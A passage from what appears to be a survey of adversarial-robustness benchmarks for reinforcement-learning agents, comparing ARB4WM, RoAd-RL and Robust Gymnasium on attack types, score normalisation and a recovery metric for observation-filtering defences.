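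Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, avoid this by dividing by a fixed maximum for each set of tasks, so a weak agent can't get a high score. Their benchmark tests four agents that plan with learned world models on 20 robot-control tasks. It includes random noise, one-step and ten-step attacks, and five different losses. Attacks on the agents' value estimates or internal picture of the world could do as much damage as attacks on their actions. The benchmark also attacks only the first half of some episodes to see whether the agent recovers. For a defence that filters observations, it reports

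recovery = (return with defence − return under attack) / (clean return − return under attack)

and calculates this again for an attacker who takes the filter into account. Filters recovered little against such an attacker. The formula breaks down for a poor policy that the attack doesn't hurt, because the denominator is then zero or negative.

*RoAd-RL* and *ARB4WM* both attack agents that have finished learning. They measure returns but not whether each changed action was worse, so a developer who uses either on a half-trained agent has to add the saved-state comparison. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) also covers attacks during training and reports them separately from attacks after training. It includes examples in which the attacker alters a PPO agent's rewards.
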